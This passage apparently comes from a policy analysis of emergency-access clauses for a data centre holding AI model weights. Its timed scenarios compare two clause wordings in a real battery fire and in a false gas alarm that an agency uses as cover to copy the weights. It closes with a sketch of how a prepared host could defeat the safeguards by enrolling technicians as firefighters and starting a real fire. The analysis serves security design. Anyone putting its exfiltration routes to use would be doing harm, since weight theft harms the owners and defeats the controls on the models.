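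All the times below are assumptions. The fire is in hall two, and the most valuable weights are in hall one. Both versions leave out automatic shutdown to show the effect of the wording alone.

| Minute | Event | Model clause | Broad clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A battery overheats, and the alarm reaches the fire brigade | – | – |
| 1 | The duty officer is helping a technician out of hall two | The dispatcher starts calling and gets no answer | Nobody has to call |
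| 9 | Twelve firefighters arrive | The guard checks the service against the list, and they enter at minute 10 | They enter at once |
| 14 | Water reaches the battery | One minute later than under the broad clause | – |
| 25 | Smoke spreads to hall one | The crew sees a warm rack and waits three minutes for a technician to open it | The crew opens the rack |
| 70 | The flames are out | – | – |
| 130 | The batteries could still reignite | The duty officer expressly agrees that four firefighters may stay | They stay for as long as it is necessary |

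The missed call adds no delay because the two minutes pass while the fire engine is on its way. The check at the gate adds one minute, and the rule about equipment adds three. If those three minutes ruined ten racks of 72 chips, the loss would be about 22 million dollars, less than one percent of the value of the chips. The owners may well accept that risk, since fires are rare and the rule applies in every emergency. They should be less willing to accept a delay when people are in danger, so the clause lets the crew move anything that blocks a rescue.

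If the hall also shut itself down when the crew entered without badges, the training run in hall one would stop at minute 25. It could restart only after six states released their shares of the key.

### A false alarm used as a pretext

Suppose there is no emergency, but a government agency tells the fire brigade that gas is leaking near hall one. The firefighters believe the report, and eight of the agency's technicians follow the fire engines in protective suits.

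| Minute | Model clause | Broad clause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The dispatcher calls, and the duty officer answers that the gas sensors are normal | Nobody calls |
| 9 | The duty officer lets the commander and two firefighters check hall one, but not the eight technicians | All twenty go in |
| 13 | The commander finds no gas | The staff are outside the fence "for their safety", and the eight connect their drives |
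| 20 | The crew leaves | Copying continues |
| 46 | The other owners already know of the alarm and the eight strangers | The eight have copied two terabytes and leave |

Under the broad clause, the false report gives the fire crew reasonable cause to enter, and "competent authorities" may include the agency. Copying the weights would still be unlawful. Article 8 of the ECMWF agreement, for instance, makes the information in the centre's archives inviolable. But the staff would have no grounds to keep the technicians out, and nobody would be there to watch them.

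Under the model clause, the eight technicians have no right to enter. They might still push past the duty officer, and without the technical measures they could then copy the weights just as quickly. But they would have to do it after a recorded refusal and in front of witnesses, including the fire commander. With automatic shutdown, they would find the servers off and the drives encrypted, and could get the weights only if they read the memory before its contents faded.

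The outcomes are much closer if the host prepares better. The host could enrol the eight technicians in the fire service months earlier, start a real fire in hall two and wait for the smoke to drive out the escorts. The technicians would then meet every entry condition in the model clause. Paragraph 3 would still forbid them to connect a drive, but only the shutdown and the divided keys could prevent them from doing so.
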